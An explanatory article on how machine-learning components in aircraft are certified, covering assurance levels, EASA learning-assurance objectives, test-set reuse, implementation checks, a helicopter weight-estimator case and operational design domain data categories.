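# Certifying machine-learning components in aerospace: data quality and acceptance criteria

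## How aircraft systems are certified, and why learned components do not fit

In aircraft certification, a public authority establishes that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The rules are mostly short and concern what a system must achieve. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, proposes a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the system meets the rule and which the authority must accept. Most applicants follow standards from industry committees. These have no legal force of their own, but the authorities recognise them.

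The standards for software assume that people decide what a program must do, write that down, and then write code that does it. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output matches the examples. This method suits tasks for which nobody can write good rules by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but it leaves the applicant without much of the evidence that a certification authority expects.

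In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) to fill the gap. Its planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA is moving toward separate AI requirements for each domain of aviation.

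### From a failure to an assurance level

A small example of the ordinary process is Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests to the pilot which altitude to fly. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a version that replaces a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (Cofer works for Collins), describes it as a deliberately low-risk trial. The first steps of certification would be the same for the algorithm and the neural network.

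Before they choose a computer or write any code, engineers ask how a function could go wrong and what would follow. This functional hazard assessment produces a list of failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large airplanes, defines a failure condition as a condition that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people and results wholly or partly from one or more failures or errors. The definition includes the phase of flight, bad weather and other outside events, because the same malfunction can be harmless in cruise and deadly on approach.

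A simplified assessment of the cruise adviser might list two failure conditions. In the first, the function gives no suggestion, and the pilots plan the level by other means. In the second, it gives a poor suggestion, and the pilots waste fuel or spend some effort rejecting it. Neither has much effect on the airplane, since the advice reaches the controls only through a pilot. The FAA's examples of a minor condition include a slight increase in workload "such as routine flight plan changes", which is close to this case. Each severity class has a limit on how often the condition may occur and, in the standards, an assurance level.

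| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
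| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour, the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of every airplane of the type divided by the total hours those airplanes fly. In a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total, a major condition at its limit of 10⁻⁵ would occur about 600 times, less than once per airplane. A hazardous condition at 10⁻⁷ would occur about six times, and a catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹ would have roughly a 6% chance of ever occurring. The FAA also prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, and it does not require a probability calculation for minor conditions.

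The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from dividing a total accident target among failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

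Figures like these suit parts that wear out or break at a known rate. A programming mistake has no such rate, because it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the wrong combination of inputs occurs. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, from failures, though an error may cause a failure. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing everything, but they cannot do this for a complex device, because they cannot list all the states it may enter or would have too many tests to run.

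Development assurance takes the place of exhaustive testing. It is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The severity of the failure condition determines the assurance level, which sets how much of this work they must do. The level can also depend on mitigation in the system's architecture (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*).

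The severity of a failure depends on how the aircraft uses the component, so failures of one learned function can range from no safety effect to catastrophic. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) examines a network that identifies which lamp is wired to an aircraft computer from its electrical behaviour. Getting a lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect. Reporting a working lamp as broken causes an early maintenance visit, which is minor, while reporting a broken lamp as working is major. If the network mistakes another device for a lamp and the computer then drives that device, the result may be a fire, which is catastrophic. The same method could serve cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A.

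### From a requirement to code and tests

Four standards cover the work that follows, each with an American and a European number. ARP4761A/ED-135 describes the methods of safety assessment, including functional hazard assessment. ARP4754B/ED-79B covers aircraft and system development, from functions down to the requirements for each item of equipment. DO-178C/ED-12C covers software items, and DO-254/ED-80 covers electronic hardware.

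The central practice in DO-178C is tracing. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the developer must link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check that code, and the results of those tests. Suppose the conventional cruise adviser must never suggest a level above what the airplane can reach at its present weight. An auditor should be able to start from that requirement, find the comparison in the code, and then find a test with a heavy airplane and its result. The links must also work in the other direction, because a line of code that traces back to no requirement may do something nobody wants.

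In structural coverage analysis, the developer runs tests derived from the requirements and measures which parts of the code they reach. If the tests miss some code, the developer must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is extraneous. The coverage required rises with the assurance level. Level D requires no structural coverage and no tracing to the source code. At level C the tests must reach every statement, and at level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. At level A the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

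### What a trained model consists of

The machine learning at issue in aviation so far is supervised learning. The developer has a set of labelled examples (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an input and uᵢ is its correct output. For a cruise adviser, x might contain the airplane's weight, the temperature and the winds, and u might be the best cruise level. Training looks for a function h_θ whose outputs are as close as possible to the labels. Here θ denotes the model's parameters, which in a neural network are mostly called weights.

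A neural network is a chain of very simple operations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. Large networks have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses any of them.

Developers divide their examples into three separate sets. They fit the weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose between candidate models and settle design choices such as the number of layers, and use the test data only to judge the final model. Durand and colleagues call the test data a certification set and want a quality or certification team to keep it hidden from the developers, because a model can do well on the examples used to develop it and badly on new ones. The term "validation" can confuse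 aerospace readers, for whom it means checking that the requirements are complete and correct.

A model that kept learning in flight would no longer be the one the authority examined. The draft standard excludes such models, and its first issue will cover only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The aircraft runs a converted copy of the frozen model, called the inference model, on an avionics computer much smaller than the machines used for training.

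A model usually needs other code around it. The cruise adviser would need code to scale the weight and temperature into the range the network expects, and more code to convert the network's output into a level that air traffic control assigns. The joint committee calls the model and this code together a machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, defines it as a bounded set of one or more models with the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent may contain several items of software and hardware, or it may be one part of a single item. System engineers assign requirements to the constituent, and everything specific to machine learning happens inside it.

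### Where the scheme breaks

The first problem is writing the requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a learned component's intended behaviour emerges from training, whereas a conventional program's is set out in "shall" statements. EASA acknowledges in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) that behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. The cruise adviser is a mild case, since engineers can compare the network with a conventional algorithm that does the same job. Runway detection, the kind of function Durand and colleagues have in mind, is harder. A team can require the system to find the runway in a given share of images, but it cannot write down which patterns of pixels make a runway. The images have to supply that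 part of the specification, and if none show wet runways at dusk, the specification has a gap that reviewers will not find by reading the documents.

Neural networks are also hard to trace to requirements. A developer could trace the short, orderly program that runs a network to a requirement to multiply and add correctly, but the network's behaviour lies in its weights. Durand and colleagues contrast these weights with the parameters of a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position from noisy sensors), which engineers derive from physics and requirements. Learned weights come from the examples, so tracing them requires first tracing the data. Even then, the effect of a single weight on the output depends on all the others. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant, because neither the layers, neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent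 design choices that lead back to a specific requirement.

Structural coverage is still easy to measure for a neural network, but it loses nearly all its value. If the test team for the conventional cruise adviser forgets about heavy airplanes, the branch of code for them never runs, the coverage tool shows the gap, and someone adds the test. A network has no such branch. It runs the same multiplications and additions for light and heavy airplanes, and every input exercises every neuron to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, so the coverage tool would not show that heavy airplanes were never tested.

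Durand and colleagues say that only a subset of the parameters is active for any given input. This is consistent with the point above. Many networks use a function φ that turns negative sums into zero, so some neurons contribute nothing to a particular answer, but the computer still calculates them, and the coverage tool counts calculations. According to Collins Aerospace, coverage of a network therefore cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

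Some of this does not apply to level D functions, because DO-178C requires coverage and tracing to source code only from level C upward. The first issue of the draft standard covers levels only up to C.

Failure conditions and their severity do not depend on how a component is built, and SAE International and EUROCAE keep the hazard assessment and the existing system, software and hardware standards in place around the new standard. There is less agreement on what should replace the lost evidence. EASA and the joint committee favour learning assurance, a set of checks on data, training and implementation that follows a W-shaped process. Durand and colleagues would put less effort into examining how a model was developed. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too fast for anyone to certify each by its internal workings, and that an authority should treat the model as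 a black box and judge it by measured performance, much as it judges hardware. The records that matter would then be the test set and those needed to rebuild the model.

This approach is attractive, and probably right that reading a model's weights is futile, but it relies heavily on the test set. A cruise adviser trained without data on heavy airplanes can still score very well if the test data contain none either. Durand and colleagues recognize this problem and ask for a test set that covers the whole range of operating conditions, including rare cases weighted by how likely they are. The same Collins Aerospace list of difficulties leaves open how to assess whether a data set is complete and representative, and whether a developer has enough data.

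## Building a learned component in verified steps

A model can score well on a poor test set, so EASA wants evidence from every step of its construction, which it calls learning assurance. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning applications that assist people or work under their oversight (Issue 02, 2024) extends the definition of development assurance to errors in a data-driven learning process. It adds that the constituent must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise well enough and be robust enough. A conventional program that computes the wrong cruise level contains a mistake that someone can fix, but a learned one will give some wrong answers even if nobody made a mistake. The applicant therefore has to say beforehand how large an error is acceptable and then show that the model stays within it.

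Most of the paper's objectives for learning assurance fall into four groups, 46 in all for supervised learning. The DA objectives cover planning and requirements, DM covers data management, LM covers training and verification of the trained model, and IMP covers implementation on the aircraft computer. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the scope to AI in general and renumbers the objectives, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The codes below are from Issue 02.

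### One V for learning and one for implementation

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. A learned component needs two Vs, which form a W, because the team has to specify and test both a trained model and the program that runs it. In the learning V, the team goes from requirements through data to training, then verifies the trained model. In the implementation V, it goes from a description of that model to software or hardware, then verifies the result on the aircraft computer. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, trace the W shape to two EASA reports on neural networks, from 2020 and 2021.

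The W-shaped process covers only the learned constituent, while the conventional parts of the system go through their own V-shaped process at the same time. The team also returns to earlier steps of the W as the work proceeds. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the design stage as more iterative than sequential, and EASA draws arrows from the later steps back to the earlier ones.

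### Requirements and data

The applicant first writes a plan for meeting each objective (DA-01). It records the requirements that system engineers have assigned to the constituent, such as those for safety, security and interfaces (DA-02). It then adds the parameters and ranges of the ODD (DA-03), the data quality requirements (DA-04) and a first architecture (DA-06). Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning check whether the ODD parameters and their ranges are correct and complete (DA-07).

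Some requirements appear only during development. Suppose the team building the cruise adviser finds that its network performs badly in very cold air and narrows the ODD to exclude it. No aircraft-level requirement calls for that limit, so it is a derived requirement. The team must report it to the system engineers and safety assessors (DA-08, DA-09), who have to decide what the airplane does when the air is that cold.

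In data management, the team collects data from identified sources, labels them, cleans and transforms them, and divides them into training, validation and test sets (DM-01 to DM-06). It checks the data against the quality requirements at every stage (DM-07), because cleaning can introduce errors. For example, deleting "outliers" from flight records may remove the few very heavy airplanes that the adviser most needs to learn from. EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers among the sources of error, and therefore wants each data set to be clearly traceable to its source and every operation to be reproducible. If the check finds a gap, the team collects more data, alters existing examples (by rotating or cropping images, say) or generates synthetic ones.

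### Training and verifying the model

Before training, the team describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets the requirements for learning (LM-02). These include the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), its link to the performance measure that matters in flight, acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and the performance expected on each data set. The team sets these levels before training because it could otherwise choose levels that the model already meets. EASA also asks for a quantifiable bound on the generalisation gap (LM-04), which is hard to provide for large networks.

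The team repeatedly fits the model, checks it on the validation data and changes the settings until performance is good enough. This produces a trained model and a record of how training went (LM-05). The team must also balance bias and variance (LM-07). A model that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), while one that is too flexible fits accidents of its particular training data (variance). The same objective requires the team to show that training is reproducible. Perotto and colleagues take this to mean making every random seed and parameter explicit, so that repeating the data split, the training and the later conversions gives exactly the same result.

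The team first uses the test data once a model has come out of this loop. It measures the model's performance and passes the figure to the safety assessment (LM-09), then tests the model against its requirements (LM-10). It checks the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11), for instance by retraining with slightly different data or another random starting point. It also checks the model's stability under sensor noise (LM-12) and its robustness in conditions such as fog (LM-13), and compares the test results with the generalisation bound (LM-14). If any result falls short, the team returns to the data or the learning settings.

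### Why going back can use up the test set

EASA warns that such a return may invalidate the test set and force the team to create a new one. The test set gives a fair estimate only if its results have not influenced the model.

Suppose a team has 1,000 test images of runways and trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which would miss 5% of runways in service. With 1,000 images, chance alone typically shifts the measured miss rate by about 0.7 percentage points either way. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will miss about 3.7% of the test images. If the team keeps that version and reports 3.7%, it will understate the miss rate in service, which is still 5%. The team can reuse a validation set to choose between versions because the validation score isn't reported as the detector's final performance.

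Engineers can also make a test set less informative without meaning to. They look at the images the model missed, notice that many show wet runways at dusk, and add more images of those conditions to the training data. This is the right repair, but it gives the model extra practice on the weaknesses that this test set exposed. The model's next score on the same images would be much weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet.

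EASA writes "may" because not every return has this effect. If the team finds that the test program read the altitude in the wrong unit, it can correct the program and run the test again, because the model has not changed. If the model has changed, a new test set requires more flights, labelling and time, so a team under pressure has a strong motive to keep the old one. Auditors would benefit from asking how many times a team ran its final test.

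The team also runs the test set on the inference model after conversion. This is legitimate because it only checks whether the converted model behaves like the original. If the converted model fails and the team retrains the model in response, the test set is used up in the same way as before.

### From the trained model to the inference model

After verification, the team freezes the weights and writes a description of the final model (LM-15). It then removes everything needed only for training, turns the weights into constants and translates the model into a format the aircraft computer can use. It may also change the arithmetic to make the model faster. The rest is conventional development under DO-178C or DO-254 (IMP-05), although EASA says that graphics processors and similar chips will need further guidance.

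All the evidence from the learning V concerns a model that ran on a training computer, so it may not apply to the converted model if the two behave differently. Even two correct programs for the same network may disagree in the last digits, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. For example, adding a to b and then adding c can give a slightly different answer from adding b to c first. Perotto and colleagues add that the usual training platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, rely on additional deployment modules that are either proprietary or opaque.

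EASA asks the applicant to set tolerances for these differences in advance (IMP-01), assess every conversion step (IMP-04) and verify that none has harmed the properties established earlier (IMP-06). Any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour, such as deleting some of its weights, belongs in the learning V, so that the team verifies the altered model (LM-06). The team then measures performance, stability and robustness again on the inference model (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on this frozen model rather than on the training environment.

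Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, give a precise meaning to "preserved". The authors work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. In their definition, an implementation preserves the model's semantics if it still meets every performance limit that the trained model met. Let f(x) be the correct answer for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the aircraft version's answer. Then for every input

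|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + |f₂(x) − f₁(x)|

If the aircraft version never differs from the trained model by more than ε, its mean error is at most the trained model's mean error plus ε. The implementation may therefore introduce a difference as large as the margin between the trained model's mean error and the limit.

They applied this to an early design of a helicopter weight estimator. Its mean error was 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, which leaves room for a difference of 0.017. The tightest margin was for R², the share of the variation in true weight that the model explains. R² was 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, which allows a difference of only 0.008. The team then ran the model on 4,288 samples in several number formats. Switching to a format with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory and often time but makes each number less precise.

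| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Of the two 16-bit floating-point formats, BF16 keeps 8 bits of precision and FP16 keeps 11. A "No" means that the guarantee no longer holds and the team would have to measure the aircraft version against the true weights. The model may still meet its performance limits, because the calculation assumes the worst difference at every sample. Only the 32-bit version also ran on an embedded processor, where the largest difference was the same.

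Comparing two versions of a model does not require correct answers, so the implementation team can run as many inputs as it likes without paying anyone to label them. But the largest difference found on a sample may not be the largest possible. Valot and colleagues point this out, and argue that the test set, to which EASA limits the performance check in IMP-08, may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation.

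They also distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can specify a model's behaviour. The lowest level gives only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number format, and the third adds the order of every operation and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. The highest level specifies how the processor carries out and rounds each operation, and two versions that match at this level give identical outputs. ONNX, a widely used exchange format for models, roughly meets the lowest level, so exporting a model to ONNX does not specify the details needed for identical outputs.

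### Integration and the final check

The team next tests the inference model inside the constituent, first on the aircraft computer and then connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors (IMP-11). Finally, engineers use conventional methods to verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system (DA-10).

EASA replaces structural coverage analysis with "verification of verification", which it applies separately to the data, the trained model and the constituent (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12). The team confirms that each requirement has a test, that it has justified every discrepancy, and that the test data cover the whole ODD, including all pairs of its parameters. For the cruise adviser, a reviewer would check that the test data include heavy airplanes in hot air. If they included no heavy airplanes at all, this check should find the gap that the code coverage tool missed,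 and the team would return to data collection to fix it.

An applicant may have to repeat earlier steps after a model is approved. If the applicant moves the model to a new aircraft computer, EASA expects no new data or training, and the work is mostly in the implementation V. To use an approved runway detector at another airport, the applicant has to define the new ODD ranges, collect data for them and repeat most of the learning V.

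### A worked case: the weight of a helicopter

Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so crews use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and help operators decide when to replace mechanical parts. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) built a network that estimates the weight during takeoff, using data from Airbus helicopters in service. They assumed assurance level C.

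The network estimates the weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for 25 steps, or about 12 seconds. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The team resets the network's memory before each estimate, so the same input always gives the same output. The constituent also includes code that scales the inputs and outputs, and rules that mark the result as invalid when the inputs lie outside the ODD. A separate learned detector of unfamiliar data is not part of the constituent because it uses unsupervised learning, which the draft standard does not cover.

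No formula connects the 14 parameters to the weight, so the team could not specify the correct output for each input and wrote statistical requirements instead.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the mean error | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Lower end of the 99% confidence interval for R² | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

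The confidence limits come from a requirement about unseen data. With a probability of at least 99%, the true value of each measure over the whole ODD must lie within 5% of its value on the test set. A mean error of 3% on the test set could then be 3.15% over the whole ODD, and an R² of 80% could be 76%.

The team used bootstrapping to find the intervals. A computer draws a new sample at random from the test errors, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean and R². It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the measures would vary between test sets of the same size. The method does not assume that the errors are normally distributed, but it can only reuse takeoffs in the test set. If the set has no takeoffs from high mountain sites, none of the 10,000 samples will have any.

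As a cross-check, the team calculated how many test samples it needed under a normal distribution:

n > (2.576 × σ / (0.05 × mean error))²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, which the team measured as 0.05, and 2.576 corresponds to 99% confidence. The formula required 1,811 samples, and the test set had 2,110. With the reported mean error of 1.9%, however, the formula would require about 18,400. It gives 1,811 only if the mean error is about 0.06, so the team probably measured the mean and standard deviation on the network's internal scale, where 0 is the empty weight and 1 the maximum. The bootstrap result supports this, since a mean error of 0.06 on that scale would put the upper end of the interval just under 2% of the maximum weight, as the team found.

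The team required the aircraft implementation to give exactly the same output as the trained model, which is the strictest possible rule. It first had to change the network, because the standard LSTM uses exponential functions, which are slow on avionics computers, and the team's version also allowed intermediate values to grow without limit. The team replaced the functions responsible with simple ones that clip values to the range from 0 to 1. Such a change alters the model's behaviour, so the model may need more training.

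The team tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight reproduced the trained model's outputs exactly on the test set. In the ninth, the processor combined a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. When the team made the compiler follow standard arithmetic strictly, that combination also matched. The code was probably correct all along, which shows that a program without a bug can fail an exact comparison.

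The weights sit in a data file separate from the code, so the team can retrain the model without rewriting the software. The team accepts new weights only if their overall size stays below that of the weights before training. Within this limit, the team could use a formal method, interval bound propagation, to calculate the range of values each layer can produce from any permitted input and so prove that no intermediate result will overflow. The evidence on stability is weaker. Changing the last digit of any input must move the output by less than 0.001, but the team tested this only on samples.

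Both requirements are also narrower than their names suggest. EASA's stability objective concerns sensor noise and its robustness objective concerns adverse conditions, but in this study the words refer to rounding and overflow. Meeting the two requirements therefore does not show compliance with LM-12 and LM-13. The team also measured the running time against a limit of one millisecond but left calculating the worst case for a full development project.

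### The draft standard and AMLAS

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. It mainly adds a formal model description, which carries the result of the learning V into the implementation V. Its scope excludes information security and human factors, which EASA includes.

The new standard does not yet fit smoothly with the old ones. In the helicopter project, Valot and colleagues found it unclear how the constituent's requirements should relate to the high-level requirements that DO-178C expects, and decided to treat the two as the same.

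AMLAS is the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes it as a stage-based process for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation documents have a different end product, but AMLAS's six stages match them fairly well.

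| Work | EASA objectives | Main product in the draft standard | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | Constituent requirements, including the ODD | Scoping; safety requirements |
| Data | DM-01 to DM-07 | Training and test data | Data management |
| Training | LM-01 to LM-07 | Trained model | Model learning |
| Verification | LM-08 to LM-14 | Results against the requirements | Model verification |
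| Implementation | LM-15, IMP-01 to IMP-12 | Model description, then deployed model | Model deployment |

The largest difference is in the last row. EASA and the joint committee give implementation a whole V, while AMLAS treats deployment as one stage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets out a similar staged lifecycle, in which deployment covers integration and plans for monitoring and updating the model. In that lifecycle, a team whose model fails can either collect more data or redefine the component's requirements. Redefining the requirements is risky because a team could loosen a limit until its model passes. Under EASA's scheme, the safety assessors would see such a change.

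Unlike a list of objectives, a safety case also requires the developer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. The two approaches can be combined. Perotto and colleagues suggest breaking each certification objective into an argument, with claims and the records that support them.

Before either document was final, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared the lifecycle planned for the standard with other guidance, including AMLAS and EASA's paper. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the committee's objectives. However, the comparison measured every document against the committee's own list, so a low score may only reflect a different purpose.

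### Does following the steps make the product safe?

A team can complete every step, file every record and still deliver an unsafe component, as it can under DO-178C. Durand and colleagues would prefer the authority to judge measured performance, and the FAA also has doubts about process-based evidence.

The steps include the measurements, and the records make those measurements believable. If the team had let test flights into the training data, the helicopter's mean error of 1.9% could reflect memorization. If it had not compared the two versions of the model, the figure might not apply to the program on the aircraft. EASA also requires version control of the data sets and tools (CM-01), without which nobody could be sure which data produced the figure. An authority that judged the model only by its score would still have to ask about all of this to trust it.

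The objection is right about what the steps leave unproven. They do not prove that next year's takeoffs will resemble the 2,110 in the test set, or that 3% is the right limit. Valot and colleagues state that limit without deriving it from a hazard. The steps also do not ensure that a team chooses the right measure, since an average can hide rare large errors. In the 2025 design the largest error was 0.55, about ten times the mean, and a terrain warning that relied on that estimate could come too late.

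EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of its objectives, and it will at first accept no learned constituents at levels A and B. It also expects applicants to reduce any remaining risk by other means. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites 2025 work by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who similarly argue that where developers can give only weak assurance for a component, the system's architecture should compensate, for example with a simpler, strongly assured guard that checks the component's output during operation. For the cruise adviser, the guard could be a few lines of conventional code that reject any flight level above what the airplane can reach at its present weight. Developers could trace each line to a requirement in the traditional way.

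## The operating domain and the categories of data within it

Data collection, the coverage check of the test set and the detection of unfamiliar inputs all depend on the ODD, so a mistake in the ODD affects all three. If the cruise adviser's ODD stops at a weight that some airplanes exceed, the coverage check will not reveal that data above that weight are missing.

Engineers have long written down the conditions in which an aircraft must work, such as its range of altitudes, speeds and temperatures. EASA considers this practice too informal for learned components. It is also too coarse, because a description of a whole system lacks the detail needed to select training data. EASA therefore asks for an operational domain (OD) for the system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for each constituent. The term ODD comes from road vehicles, where it refers to the whole driving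 system rather than a constituent.

### From the aircraft's domain to the model's

Members of the joint standards committee developed a vocabulary for these domains as groundwork for the draft standard. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the OD as a specification of all foreseeable operating conditions in which a product should fulfil its missions. Engineers pass the OD down like any other requirement, from the aircraft to a system, a subsystem, the constituent and finally the model, and refine it at each step. The portion that a layer receives is its ODD.

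A constituent's ODD may match the OD, cover only the feasible part of it, or extend beyond it to make the component more robust. The model's ODD may be smaller than the constituent's, and a constituent with several models has a separate ODD for each.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of a domain into three groups:

- Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft. For the cruise adviser these are temperature and wind, and for a camera system they include brightness and blur.
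- Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude, its angles and its Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound).
- System health parameters state whether the component must keep working with worn parts or failed sensors. The cruise adviser's ODD might state whether it must still give advice after a temperature sensor fails.

Each parameter has a range and, where it matters, a distribution. The ranges together form a box with one dimension per parameter, but the ODD usually fills only part of the box because the parameters depend on each other. A heavy airplane cannot reach the highest cruise levels, so the corner of the box that combines the greatest weight with the greatest altitude is empty. EASA asks applicants to state such dependencies, which can shrink the space to be checked. In a test on a collision avoidance system, *From High-Dimensional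 Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) cut that space by roughly 60%, partly by applying physical constraints, and kept every safety-relevant combination.

### Seven categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that a component may meet in operation.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD's statistical distribution, and correct with respect to the requirements |
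| Outlier | Outside the ODD |
| Edge case | On the boundary of the ODD, with exactly one parameter at a valid extreme (its minimum or maximum) |
| Feasible corner case | At least one parameter at an extreme of its valid range; part of the intended function, so inside the ODD, at one of its vertices |
| Infeasible corner case | At least one parameter at an extreme of its valid range; not part of the intended function, so outside the ODD |
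| Inlier | In the interior of the ODD because of an error in data management, such as a wrong unit |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as described, but an outlier if the description had included at least one more parameter |

In this classification, "anomalies" covers inliers, outliers (with infeasible corner cases) and novelties. "Edge case" has a narrower meaning here than for road vehicles, where it usually means a rare or surprising situation.

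A separate classification concerns which part of the system has to deal with the data. In-sample data are inputs from the model's development that it will also meet in service, and out-of-sample data are inputs that it will meet for the first time in service. Kaakai and colleagues count test data as in-sample, although statisticians usually reserve the term for training data. The remaining labels depend on the two ODDs:

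- Data inside the model's ODD are the in-sample and out-of-sample data together. The model must process them.
- Data outside the model's ODD, in this scheme, are still inside the constituent's. The model must not process them, but the constituent must, for example by detecting them and switching to another function.
- Data outside the constituent's ODD must not reach the constituent. The subsystem around it has to deal with them.

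### A takeoff function, point by point

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number in which an aircraft may fly. Engineers assign a learned constituent to the takeoff part of the envelope, which covers Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet.

Heavy cargo airplanes often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The designers may have meant to exclude them. If not, a requirement is missing, and operators will discover that the real upper limit is closer to Mach 0.5. The developers also have too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The example therefore has three domains: the model's, the constituent's as specified, and the constituent's as operated.

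| Mach number, altitude | Model's ODD | Constituent's ODD as specified | Constituent's ODD as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| 0, 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case | Edge case |
| 0.4, 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case | Edge case |
| 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
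| 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

Kaakai and colleagues classify most of these points, and the classifications of the rest follow from the same definitions. The last point is infeasible because an airplane cannot stand still at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists.

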